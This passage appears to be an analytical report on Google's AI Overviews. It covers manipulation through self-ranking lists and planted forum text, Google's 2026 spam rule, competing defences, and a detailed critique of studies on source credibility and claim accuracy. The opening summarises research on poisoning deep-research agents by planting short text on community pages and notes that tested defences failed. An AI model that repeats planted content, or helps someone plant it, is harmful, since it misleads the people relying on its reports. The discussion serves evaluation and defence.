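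Someone who wants to influence a summary can also add text to other people's pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many related searches and write a long report, and found that the agents kept returning to the same few community pages. In simulations, adding a short text to one such page got it cited in 38–51% of the reports on a topic.

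The experiment used three open-source agents, so its percentages don't apply to AI Overviews. But a popular forum thread could easily appear in the results of more than one search in a query fan-out.

### Google's 2026 rule

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam that opens its spam policies. Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions shows that the definition already covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Search into ranking content highly, and now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced, and PPC Land (2026) agrees that it added no new ones.

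Google prohibits practices such as mass-producing pages of little value, hiding text from human visitors, buying links to improve a page's ranking, spamming forums and publishing fake contact details for a business. In its guide for website owners, Google adds that creating a separate page for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate AI responses, breaks the rule on mass production.

The policy doesn't mention lists in which a company ranks itself first. PPC Land includes "inauthentic mentions" among the prohibited practices, but that phrase comes from the guide, where Google only says that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". It is therefore unclear whether a company breaks the policy by publishing one such list, though publishing a thousand probably would.

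Google enforces the policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. As of late June, Google hadn't explained how it would police AI answers specifically, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026). Since AI Overviews start from ranked results, demoting a page should usually make it less likely to appear in a summary. In a data void, demotion may not be enough, because the page can still be the best match.

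There is little evidence that the new wording has had an effect. Ray found that dozens of sites with many self-promoting lists began losing search traffic around 20 January 2026, four months before the change. Many of these sites had also mass-produced AI-written pages, so the lists may not have been the main cause.

A later measurement by Ray, again using 100 business software searches, looks more promising. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a self-ranking page left its brand out of the recommendation. The spring figure was 69%, but it was a share of cited pages rather than answers, so the two may not be comparable. The 38% fall in citations is more direct evidence that Google is using these lists less, though any of the four spam updates Google released in 2026, or a change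 of model, could have caused it. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since she advises companies whose sites Google has demoted.

Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* found that citations of list articles in AI Overviews were flat or rising, while ChatGPT's fell by 30%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ray, because Seer counted lists of every kind. Google may be citing more lists from magazines and review sites and fewer from companies ranking themselves.

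Google's own staff don't treat the problem as solved. In October, Google's John Mueller said in an interview that the company's systems would "eventually" catch up with such tactics (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). A month later, Google was still asking marketing chiefs to give up "Top 10" lists (Southern, 2026, *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*).

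### Comparing the defences

The table estimates how four defences would deal with the cases above.

| Defence | Hot-dog post | Company's own "best" list | False hotline | Text planted on a forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | Would probably miss a single post | Good against sites with hundreds of lists | Might catch known scam numbers | Unreliable |
| Independent corroboration | Would stop it | Would stop most | Weak if the number is on several sites | Weak if the text is on several pages |
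| Discounting what sources claim about themselves | Would stop it | Would stop most | No help, since the page poses as someone else's | No help, since the page belongs to someone else |
| No summary from one interested page | Would stop it | No help, since many pages exist | No help | Little help |

Spam detection acts before the model sees a page, and it looks for patterns that a single answer wouldn't reveal, such as a site with a thousand nearly identical lists. But Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reports Google research suggesting that AI-written spam is getting harder to catch and that judging the content alone may no longer be enough. Planted comments are also hard to catch because they read like real advice. Search Engine Journal reports that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried three defences: removing user-generated pages, screening them with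 a language model, and checking the finished report for doubtful claims. None stopped the attack without making the results worse.

Requiring a second source protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. Two careless writers rarely make the same error, so a second source is strong evidence that the first was not a slip. But someone who has planted one false page can plant another, and the second page then adds almost no evidence. The system therefore has to check who is behind the pages as well as whether they agree. It also has to check whether each page supports or disputes the claim, or it will count an article exposing a hoax as evidence for the hoax.

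Discounting self-praise makes sense because almost every company praises itself. To use invented numbers, suppose that ten products are equally likely to be the best, and that the maker of the best product would rank it first 95% of the time, while other makers would rank their own products first 90% of the time. Seeing a maker rank its own product first then raises the chance that it is the best from 10% to only about 10.5%. Now suppose that a rival would put the best product second on its list 60% of the time, but any given weaker product only 20% of the time. Seeing a product in second place raises the chance that it is the best from 10% to 25%. This may be why a biased list is still somewhat useful to Google, although a company could fill the other places with weak competitors.

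The discount should apply to opinions and achievements, not to every fact. A cruise line is a poor judge of its own quality but the best source for its own phone number. Google should therefore accept a company's number only from its official site or a verified listing, even if many other pages agree on a different one. This rule would have excluded the hotline that supposedly served Royal Caribbean, Disney and Princess, which was also suspicious because three competitors would be unlikely to share a number.

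The simplest response to a void like Germain's is to withhold the summary, which would have harmed almost nobody in his case. Withholding it would do more harm in the case of a new plumbing firm whose own website is the only page about it. A summary could instead give the firm's opening hours and service area, attribute them to the firm, and leave out its claim to be the best plumber in town.

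## Measuring the quality of the cited sources

Google's defences against weak and planted pages should affect which links appear beside its summaries, and anyone can compare those links with the ordinary results. Two careful studies did so in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible than the other sites on the same results page, while Agnoli and colleagues found that, for health questions, the cited pages were slightly worse than the top five results.

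Two conflicting findings about source quality can both be right, because some measurement choices can reverse the result. Researchers have to choose which searches to run, whether to score whole sites or single pages, which ordinary search results to use for comparison, and how to treat links that have no score.

### Searches about sport and searches about health

Xu and colleagues used trending searches. Of the 36,895 cited links they could score, half came from searches about sport or entertainment and only 509 from searches about health. Their average therefore reflects sources cited for sport and entertainment much more than sources cited for health. Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, asked only health questions.

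The topic alone doesn't explain the conflict. Within health, Xu and colleagues also found higher scores for the cited sites, 0.737 against 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that comparison is based on only 74 summaries.

### Scoring the site or the page

The 0-to-1 scale is a site score called PC1, which other researchers had built from several sets of credibility ratings of news sites, some by experts and some by the public. PC1 stands for first principal component, the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of what the ratings have in common. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The list covers 11,520 sites, so a program can score a very large number of links without anyone reading a page.

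Site scores such as PC1 usually treat good and bad pages on the same site the same. This matters a lot for health, because Google's US health summaries cite YouTube more than any other site, according to *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026). A surgeon's lecture and an advertisement for a miracle cure on YouTube would count as equally credible. A rating of news sites is also a poor fit for pages that aren't news. For example, the National Football League's site has no PC1 score, though it is the obvious source for the league's schedule.

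Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages instead, using six yes-or-no criteria. Four come from a set published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, and two from HONcode, a certification scheme for health websites. The table gives the average share of pages that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Cited pages | Top five results |
|---|---|---|
| Names an author or reviewer with credentials | 50% | 50% |
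| Gives references | 48% | 49% |
| Discloses funding or conflicts of interest | 32% | 35% |
| Shows a date | 63% | 65% |
| Has a qualified person or recognised institution behind it | 59% | 64% |
| Presents itself as a supplement to a doctor, not a substitute | 58% | 59% |

The cited pages scored lower on references, disclosure, dates and institutional backing. The differences on the other two criteria could be due to chance. The largest gap is only five percentage points, and with 3,103 questions in the comparison, even a one-point difference can be statistically significant. About two thirds of the pages in each group disclosed nothing about funding or conflicts of interest, which seems a bigger problem than the difference between the groups.

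A program applied the criteria using fairly crude rules. For example, two links to other websites in an article's text were enough to count as references. The program agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgments, but those judgments covered only 29 pages, found with three questions.

The criteria also measure how open a page is about its origins, not whether its advice is right. A shop selling useless supplements could score well by naming a doctor, adding a date and linking to two papers. The comparison left out videos because they have no page text to score, so it excluded what may be the most-cited site.

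Agnoli and colleagues also found that the Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top-five results but only 4.7% of the cited pages, and that the share of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) fell from 3.1% to 1.5%. The shares of commercial health publishers rose, from 1.4% to 2.0% for WebMD and from 1.3% to 1.8% for Healthline.

Those figures are shares, however, and the summaries linked to many more pages in total. By count, the Cleveland Clinic hardly changed, with 1,158 pages among the top-five results and 1,119 among the cited pages. WebMD rose from 200 to 471, and Healthline from 181 to 416. The summaries therefore seem to add commercial pages more than they remove hospital ones, although the NHS fell from 442 pages to 364.

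*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that official sources are also underrepresented beyond health. In 11,500 searches run in December 2025, AI Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary results to link to government and educational institutions. They were also less likely to link to sites that block Google-Extended, a setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. Publishers that block it include Reuters, the BBC and Nature. Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews, and the reason for the pattern is unclear because sites that block it may differ in other ways.

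### The first result, the top five or the whole page

Among the links that Xu and colleagues could score, the cited sites averaged 0.732 and the first-page results averaged 0.611. That gap is almost as large as the one between the scores of Reuters and The New York Times.

But their first page is much longer than the familiar ten links. They collected about 32 links per search, and half of them led to social media, forums or video sites. Few people read that far down, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the first few results:

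| Ordinary results counted | Cited sites | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The figure for the cited sites changes slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one scored link on both sides.)

The first ordinary search result is clearly more credible than the average cited site. The top five results have almost the same average credibility as the cited sites, which score higher only when lower-ranked results are included. Extending the list from five results to ten lowers the average score of the ordinary results from 0.740 to 0.696, which implies an average of roughly 0.65 for results six to ten.

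Instead of cutting the list off at some point, a researcher can give lower results less weight. Xu and colleagues gave the result in position *r* a weight proportional to

ρ^(*r* − 1),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the ordinary results win by 0.744 to 0.728. With ρ = 0.8, the weights shrink more slowly (1, 0.8, 0.64) and the cited sites win by 0.728 to 0.707. So the verdict depends on how fast readers lose interest. Agnoli and colleagues cite estimates that people look at as few as the first three to five results, which favours the steeper weights.

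Comparing the cited sources with the top five results is the more useful way to tell whether the summary is replacing better reading. The two studies nearly agree on this comparison, since both found the cited sources slightly worse. Comparing the cited sources with the whole page of results shows that Google is clearly choosier about the pages it cites than about the pages it lists.

Even a comparison with the top five search results is somewhat unfair to the summaries. In the health study, summaries that cited any sources cited 8.5 on average, so the comparison sets the five highest-ranked results against all of a summary's sources. Google shows three of a summary's links without a further click, and it would be fairer to compare those three with the first three results.

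Grossman and colleagues compared the popularity, but not the credibility, of the first ordinary result and the first cited source. The first ordinary result came from one of the thousand most popular sites in 52.7% of searches, compared with 40.0% for the first cited source. Popular sites aren't necessarily reliable, but the gap suggests that the summaries' sources would still compare poorly with ordinary results if only the most visible links were counted.

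### Links without a score

Xu and colleagues could score 60.4% of the cited links and 48.6% of the first-page links. Most of the unscored links belonged to social platforms and brands.

It is possible to work out how wrong the missing scores could make the result. Suppose the unscored cited links would have averaged 0.5. The average for all cited links would then be

0.604 × 0.732 + 0.396 × 0.5 = 0.640.

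The unscored links on the first page would have to average about 0.67 to match that. This is possible if most of them were official sites like the football league's, but unlikely if many were social media posts.

Another check in the same paper shows how much depends on which sites have scores at all. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other ratings, each time keeping only the sites that both lists covered. On the sites that PC1 shares with Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets, PC1 put the cited sites ahead by 0.133. On the sites it shares with a rating called Lasser, PC1 put them ahead by only 0.008. For a third rating, Burdisso, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, the figure was 0.005. (Burdisso's own scores put the cited sites 0.007 behind, which could easily be chance.)

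These tests used the same PC1 scores but different sets of sites. The first-page average was 0.827 with the Lasser sites instead of 0.608, so the sites that dropped out must have had low scores. Most of them were probably social platforms.

A rough calculation supports this. User-generated content made up 14.2% of the cited links and 49.9% of the first-page links. If all of it scored 0.4 and everything else scored 0.8, the averages would be 0.74 for the cited links and 0.60 for the first page, close to what Xu and colleagues measured. The cited sites' advantage may therefore come almost entirely from Google citing less social media rather than picking better publishers.

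Missing scores are a bigger problem for *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), which concluded that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search does. Aral, Li and Zuo ran 11,372 searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually in 243 countries, and looked up the results in Media Bias/Fact Check, counting both its medium and low grades as low credibility. The sources AI Overviews cited were significantly more likely than ordinary search results to be in the low group.

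However, the ratings covered only 18.7% of the cited sites and 20.8% of those in ordinary search results, so the conclusion leaves out about four fifths of the links. The text also omits the size of the difference, and with 2.8 million results even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Repeating the same searches in many countries adds less evidence than running the same number of different searches.

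Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings and, unlike Aral and colleagues, reported the size of the gap. They asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sites with a medium or low rating made up 11.4% of the cited sources and 10.6% of the ordinary results, a difference of eight in every thousand. About half of all sources had a rating. If the gap Aral and colleagues found is about as small, it matters much less than their wording suggests.

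### Social media, forums and video

Studies also disagree about whether AI Overviews use more or less user-generated content than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found a lower share in all 19 of their topics. In health, user-generated content made up 10.7% of cited links and 26.7% of first-page links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) also reports a lower share in AI Overviews, but the difference is smaller. Social platforms supplied 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary results. Reddit appeared in the ordinary results for 42% of searches and in the AI Overviews for 7%.

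*Who Gets Cited in Google AI Overviews?* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2026) examined news outlets and user-generated content in searches outside health. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the study found that AI Overviews rely on more user-generated content than ordinary results do.

Part of the explanation may be that the pattern differs by platform. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more often than ordinary results did, and Facebook less often. The total could therefore rise or fall depending on which platform dominates a sample. It could also depend on what a researcher counts as an ordinary result. Google often shows videos in a separate box, and a researcher who excludes it will find few YouTube links among the ordinary results and many in the summaries.

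Google owns YouTube, so YouTube's gains could reflect self-interest. They don't prove favouritism, because videos suit many how-to searches. As with Reddit, a fair test would compare YouTube with similar video sites on the same searches.

Even a small share of user-generated content can lead to a false answer. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. An average would count that post as one link among several, although it was apparently the only source of the answer.

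### How far the cited sources overlap with ordinary results

Agnoli and colleagues found that the AI Overview cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results in their health data. These made up 27% of the pages it cited (6,412 of 23,657). That 27% can be compared with Xu and colleagues' finding that 31.5% of cited sites were among the top five, because both are shares of the cited sources.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 4,706 searches, 53% of the cited sites were outside the top ten results and 27% were outside the top hundred.

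Grossman and colleagues compared the cited pages with the ordinary search results using Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the total number of different pages across the two. The average was 0.18. With about 9.2 cited pages and 8.8 ordinary results per search, that means roughly 2.7 shared pages, or 30% of the cited ones.

| Ordinary results searched | Counts as a match | Share of cited sources found there | Study |
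|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Same page | 27% | Agnoli and colleagues |
| Top five | Same site | 31.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| First page, about nine results | Same page | About 30% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Top ten | Same site | 47% | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Top ten | Same site | 48.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| First page, about 32 links | Same site | 70.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Top 100 | Same site | 73% | Kirsten and colleagues |

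These results are surprisingly consistent, given how different the searches were. Most cited pages are not among the few results that people usually read, and about a quarter of cited sites are not in the top hundred.

Cited sites that were missing from the first page of search results were not worse on average than those that appeared there. In the trending searches, the missing sites made up 29.8% of cited sites and had an average PC1 score of 0.757, compared with 0.724 for the others. Only 3.4% of the links to the missing sites led to user-generated content, compared with 18.5% for the others. These averages could still hide low-quality sources in data voids.

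The cited sources also change from one run to the next. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 searches twice at the same time, the two sets of cited pages had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after about two months and found an overlap of 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary results. Averages over thousands of searches can still be reliable, but a single check of one search is a poor guide to the sources the next person will see.

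### Which disagreements the design explains

| Study | Searches | Score | Comparison | Verdict on the cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, half of them about sport | Site credibility, 0 to 1 | Whole first page | More credible |
| Xu and colleagues, re-analysis | The same | The same | Top five | Almost level, slightly behind |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | Six criteria for each page | Top five, without videos | Slightly worse on four criteria, level on two |
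| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 general searches, in up to 243 countries | Site credibility, high or low | First page | Less credible, by an unstated amount |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians | Site credibility, questionable or not | First page | Very slightly less credible |
| Hagar and Diakopoulos | Outside health | Share of user-generated content | Ordinary results | More user-generated content |
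| *Answer Bubbles* | Several topics | Share from social platforms | First page | Less from social platforms |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 searches on several topics | Site popularity | Top ten and top 100 | Slightly less popular |

The first and third rows appear to conflict mostly because they use different comparisons. The health questions, the page-level criteria and the missing videos could all have contributed to the small difference that remains.

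The findings of Xu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Aral and colleagues. Xu and colleagues suggested that sorting sites into a few broad classes had hidden real differences in credibility. But the cited sites still scored higher when they used Media Bias/Fact Check's coarse ratings, so the choice of rating can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

A more likely explanation is the length of the results page. If Aral and colleagues collected about ten ordinary results per search, as the other studies that used the same collection service did, their comparison would have left out much of the social media that lowered the quality of the longer page. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between November 2025, when their collection ended, and March 2026. Splitting their results into the top three, five and ten would test the first explanation, and rerunning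 their searches would test the second.

The studies also disagree about whether AI Overviews favor popular sites, and their designs don't obviously explain why. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the thousand most visited sites more often than ordinary results did, while Grossman and colleagues and Kirsten and colleagues found the opposite. The first group ranked sites with a list from the network company Cisco, and the other two used one called Tranco. Scoring one set of links with both lists would be an easy way to test whether the choice of list explains the disagreement.

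## Checking claims against the cited pages and against the facts

Ratings of the cited sources do not show whether those sources support the summary's claims or whether the claims are true. Researchers have measured both, and their results differ widely.

### How a program checks support

To check the summaries from their trending searches, Xu and colleagues first had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each summary into claims that state one fact and make sense alone. A paragraph about the 2026 NFL Draft, for instance, became 13 claims, including that ABC would broadcast the draft. They then downloaded the text of the cited pages, and the model compared each claim with all of that text and gave the claim one of five labels. Finally, two people checked samples of the model's work.

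| Label | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, and a cited page confirms it | 84.6% |
| Vague support | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m., but the cited page gives that time for 2025 | 4.4% |
| Sources in conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but one cited page has 2023 and another 2024 | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit | 2.7% |
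| Not mentioned | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions | 7.0% |

Of the 98,020 claims, 89.0% had clear or vague support and 11.0% had neither. Counting vague support as support is fairly generous. In one example the researchers gave the model, a page about "several hardware upgrades" vaguely supports a claim that a phone has a better camera.

The human checks were mostly reassuring. People found problems with only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model extracted, and agreed with 98 of 100 of its verdicts on whether the cited pages supported the claims. But the model missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows how well the cited pages supported those.

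However, that sample contained only 20 verdicts of each kind, so people checked the "clear" label, which covers most of the data, on only 20 claims. They disagreed with one "clear" verdict and one "vague" verdict, and in both cases the model had overstated the support. If 5% of all the claims the model counted as supported had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15%, not 11%.

Unsupported claims were also concentrated in certain summaries. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of summaries. That share would be only 22% if every summary had 13 claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but some summaries were much worse than others. In 2.7% of summaries, the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims.

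### Pages the program couldn't read

Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which often require a login or block automated visits. So if a summary took a fact from a YouTube video, the model would have labelled the claim as unsupported unless another cited page backed it up.

To see how much this could matter, they counted the contradicted or unmentioned claims in summaries that cited at least one such site. There were 5,658. If the unread pages supported every one of them, the unsupported share would fall to

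(10,816 − 5,658) / 98,020 = 5.3%.

This figure is almost certainly too low. It counts a Facebook post cited for one sentence as support for every other doubtful sentence in the summary. It also counts a contradicted claim as supported if a social media page agrees with it, but the study would label that claim "sources in conflict", which is still unsupported. Only the unmentioned claims could move from unsupported to supported, and removing all of them, about 4,230, gives 6.7%.

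Correct claims can look unsupported when they rely on live information. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mostly because people were searching for the weather. Google takes current temperatures and rain chances from a live feed, and the cited weather page had often changed by the time the researchers' crawler reached it, sometimes days later. Searches about school closures had the same problem.

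Weather summaries have little effect on the total because they make up only 128 of the 7,583 summaries. If they were average in length, leaving them out would lower the unsupported share from 11.0% to roughly 10.3%. Saving the cited pages when each summary appears would avoid most of the problem.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

In the health study by Agnoli and colleagues, the cited pages appeared to support a much smaller share of claims. The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages Google had linked to it. They used HallOumi, an open model that estimates how likely it is that a text supports a sentence. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. In one summary, Google advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages cited for that advice recommended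 it.

HallOumi makes mistakes, and it is possible to correct for them after measuring how often they happen. Two people judged 100 of the statements themselves. They found 67 supported, and HallOumi agreed on 51 of these, or 76.1%. They found 33 unsupported, and HallOumi agreed on 30, or 90.9%. (Statisticians call these two rates sensitivity and specificity.)

Suppose the true share of supported statements is θ. HallOumi will pass 76.1% of the supported statements and wrongly pass 9.1% of the others, so the share it passes should be

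0.471 = 0.761θ + 0.091(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. The corrected estimate should come with an interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge's accuracy as well as the data. For the health summaries, the 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval around the uncorrected figure, 46.1% to 48.2%, is much narrower only because it doesn't account for HallOumi's mistakes.

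The interval is wide because the human check was small. HallOumi wrongly passed three of 33 unsupported statements. The corrected figure would be 49.9% if it had wrongly passed six, and 61.9% if it had passed none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero. With a judge that is right 60% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point change in the observed share moves the corrected figure by five points.

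The 56.7% excludes another 4,996 factual statements that had no link. If they count as unsupported, the share of supported statements falls to about 40%, which is the more relevant figure for a reader who wants to check a health summary by following its links.

### The Oumi test

The best-known accuracy figures come from Oumi, the AI start-up that built HallOumi. At the request of The New York Times, it ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test set of questions that each have a single undisputed answer. According to the Times article in the Miami Herald, AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February, after the move to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

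Those percentages are based on fewer searches than the article suggests. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Oumi kept only summaries in which every link pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. That left 1,609 summaries for February, of which 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

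The rise from 37% to 56% matches a comparison of just 158 searches for which Oumi had usable summaries from both rounds. Webb describes these figures as shares of all answers; as shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Either way, the increase is too large to dismiss as chance, but the new model may not be the cause, since Google could also have changed how it retrieves pages or chooses links in those four months.

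"Accurate" here means that the summary answered the question correctly. Oumi had no answer key for anything else in the text, so an error in a supporting detail would not have counted. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary about Dick Drago, a former baseball player, that gave the right age at death but the wrong date. Such a summary would count as accurate only if the question asked for his age.

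One of the wrong answers concerned the year in which Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. The summary linked to three pages:

- a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, with photographs from a visit and no opening date
- a travel blog with inexact information about the opening
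- a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987

A lenient judge could call the answer supported, because 1987 appears on a cited page. Xu and colleagues would presumably have labelled it "sources in conflict". If the system read the whole Wikipedia article, it had the right year and could have reported the disagreement or looked for a newspaper from 1986.

### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that SimpleQA's questions don't resemble what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) gives the fullest account of these complaints.

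The complaint about AI grading is partly justified for the support figures and less so for the accuracy figures. Oumi used GPT-5 to grade accuracy, and a model like that can easily compare a year in a summary with a year in an answer key. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. Oumi used an unreleased successor to HallOumi for this, and the human check that Webb describes covered only 25 accurate summaries. The check found almost no errors, but 25 summaries are too few to estimate an error rate with confidence.

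Errors in the answer key would mostly make Google look worse than it is, by marking right answers wrong. Google prefers its own version of the test, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. If so, errors in the key probably explain some of the 9% but not most of it.

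Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer, so the set is harder than a random sample of simple factual searches. It also excludes questions whose answers change or are open to dispute, and AI Overviews may do worse on those. The 91% figure could therefore understate or overstate accuracy in everyday use. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing an accuracy rate for a random sample of real searches.

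Google's own testing suggests that search results improve accuracy. Gemini 3 working alone was wrong 28% of the time, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews fits that claim, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times article combined Oumi's 9% with Google's search traffic and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The traffic figure comes from Google's *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025), which reports more than 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 571 million an hour, 9% of which is about 51 million.

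But this calculation assumes that every search gets a summary. Only 13.7% of the trending searches studied by Xu and colleagues did, and at that rate the total falls to about 7 million false summaries an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a maximum of 225 billion a year, which is what the calculation produces if half of all searches get a summary.

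The error rate is just as uncertain, since it comes from deliberately difficult questions. The table also shows the result for a hypothetical rate of 3%.

| Searches with a summary | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Wrong answers an hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 million | 17 million |
| Half | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2.3 million |

The 13.7% isn't a firm figure for all of Google either, because half of the trending searches were about sport and few were full questions. "Millions an hour" is a reasonable conclusion, but "tens of millions" would require AI Overviews to appear often and to be wrong about as often as Oumi found. These totals count a wrong opening date for a museum the same as a wrong dose of a medicine, and they don't show how often people would have found the same wrong answer in the ordinary links.

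### Why the support figures differ so much

The three studies put the share of supported claims at 89%, 67% and 47%, largely because they counted different things.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending | Short factual questions | Long health questions |
| What counts as one claim | A single fact, about 13 per summary | A claim or sentence, about 3 per summary | A paragraph or bullet point |
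| Text checked | Full text of every cited page | Only the passages that the links pointed to | Full text of the pages linked to that statement |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The choice of which text to check a claim against probably matters most. Suppose a correct sentence about fever links to a page about rashes, and the summary links to the page that covers fever two paragraphs later. Xu and colleagues would call the sentence supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. Oumi might reject it even with the right link if the supporting sentence lay outside the highlighted passage. A researcher who wants to know whether Google invented something should search all the cited pages. Checking only the linked page is closer to what a reader does to verify one sentence.

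The health topic can't be the whole explanation. Health had the best support of any category in the trending searches, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 summaries. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were more complex, but in their data support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. Limiting the analysis to shorter, single questions raised support from 47.1% to 49.9%. HallOumi's strictness accounts for roughly another ten points.

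The health study, however, counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences had support, so a paragraph with two supported sentences and one invented one would pass.

Headlines also give some results as a share of claims and others as a share of whole summaries. A finding that 11% of claims are unsupported sounds much better than one that more than half of correct answers aren't fully supported, yet 58% of summaries in the trending searches had at least one unsupported claim. Applying all three methods to the same few hundred summaries, with the same counting rules, would show how much they still disagree.

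### What physicians expected from the answers

To measure accuracy in health, Agnoli and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote separate marking criteria for each question. An answer might gain 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 of these criteria.

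The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content and 11% were for errors in the text, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of the medical claims were false. The completeness score is low partly because physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which are slightly longer than AI Overviews.

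For 2,065 of the summaries, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The more worrying result is that 22.2% of these summaries, or about 458, included such a claim. This rate shouldn't be applied to all health searches, because it covers only questions where doctors could foresee a mistake.

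The 22.2% figure also depends on GPT-4.1's marking. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that comparison used general criteria shared by many questions, not the specific warnings behind the 22.2%. It would be useful for doctors to read a sample of the 458 summaries.

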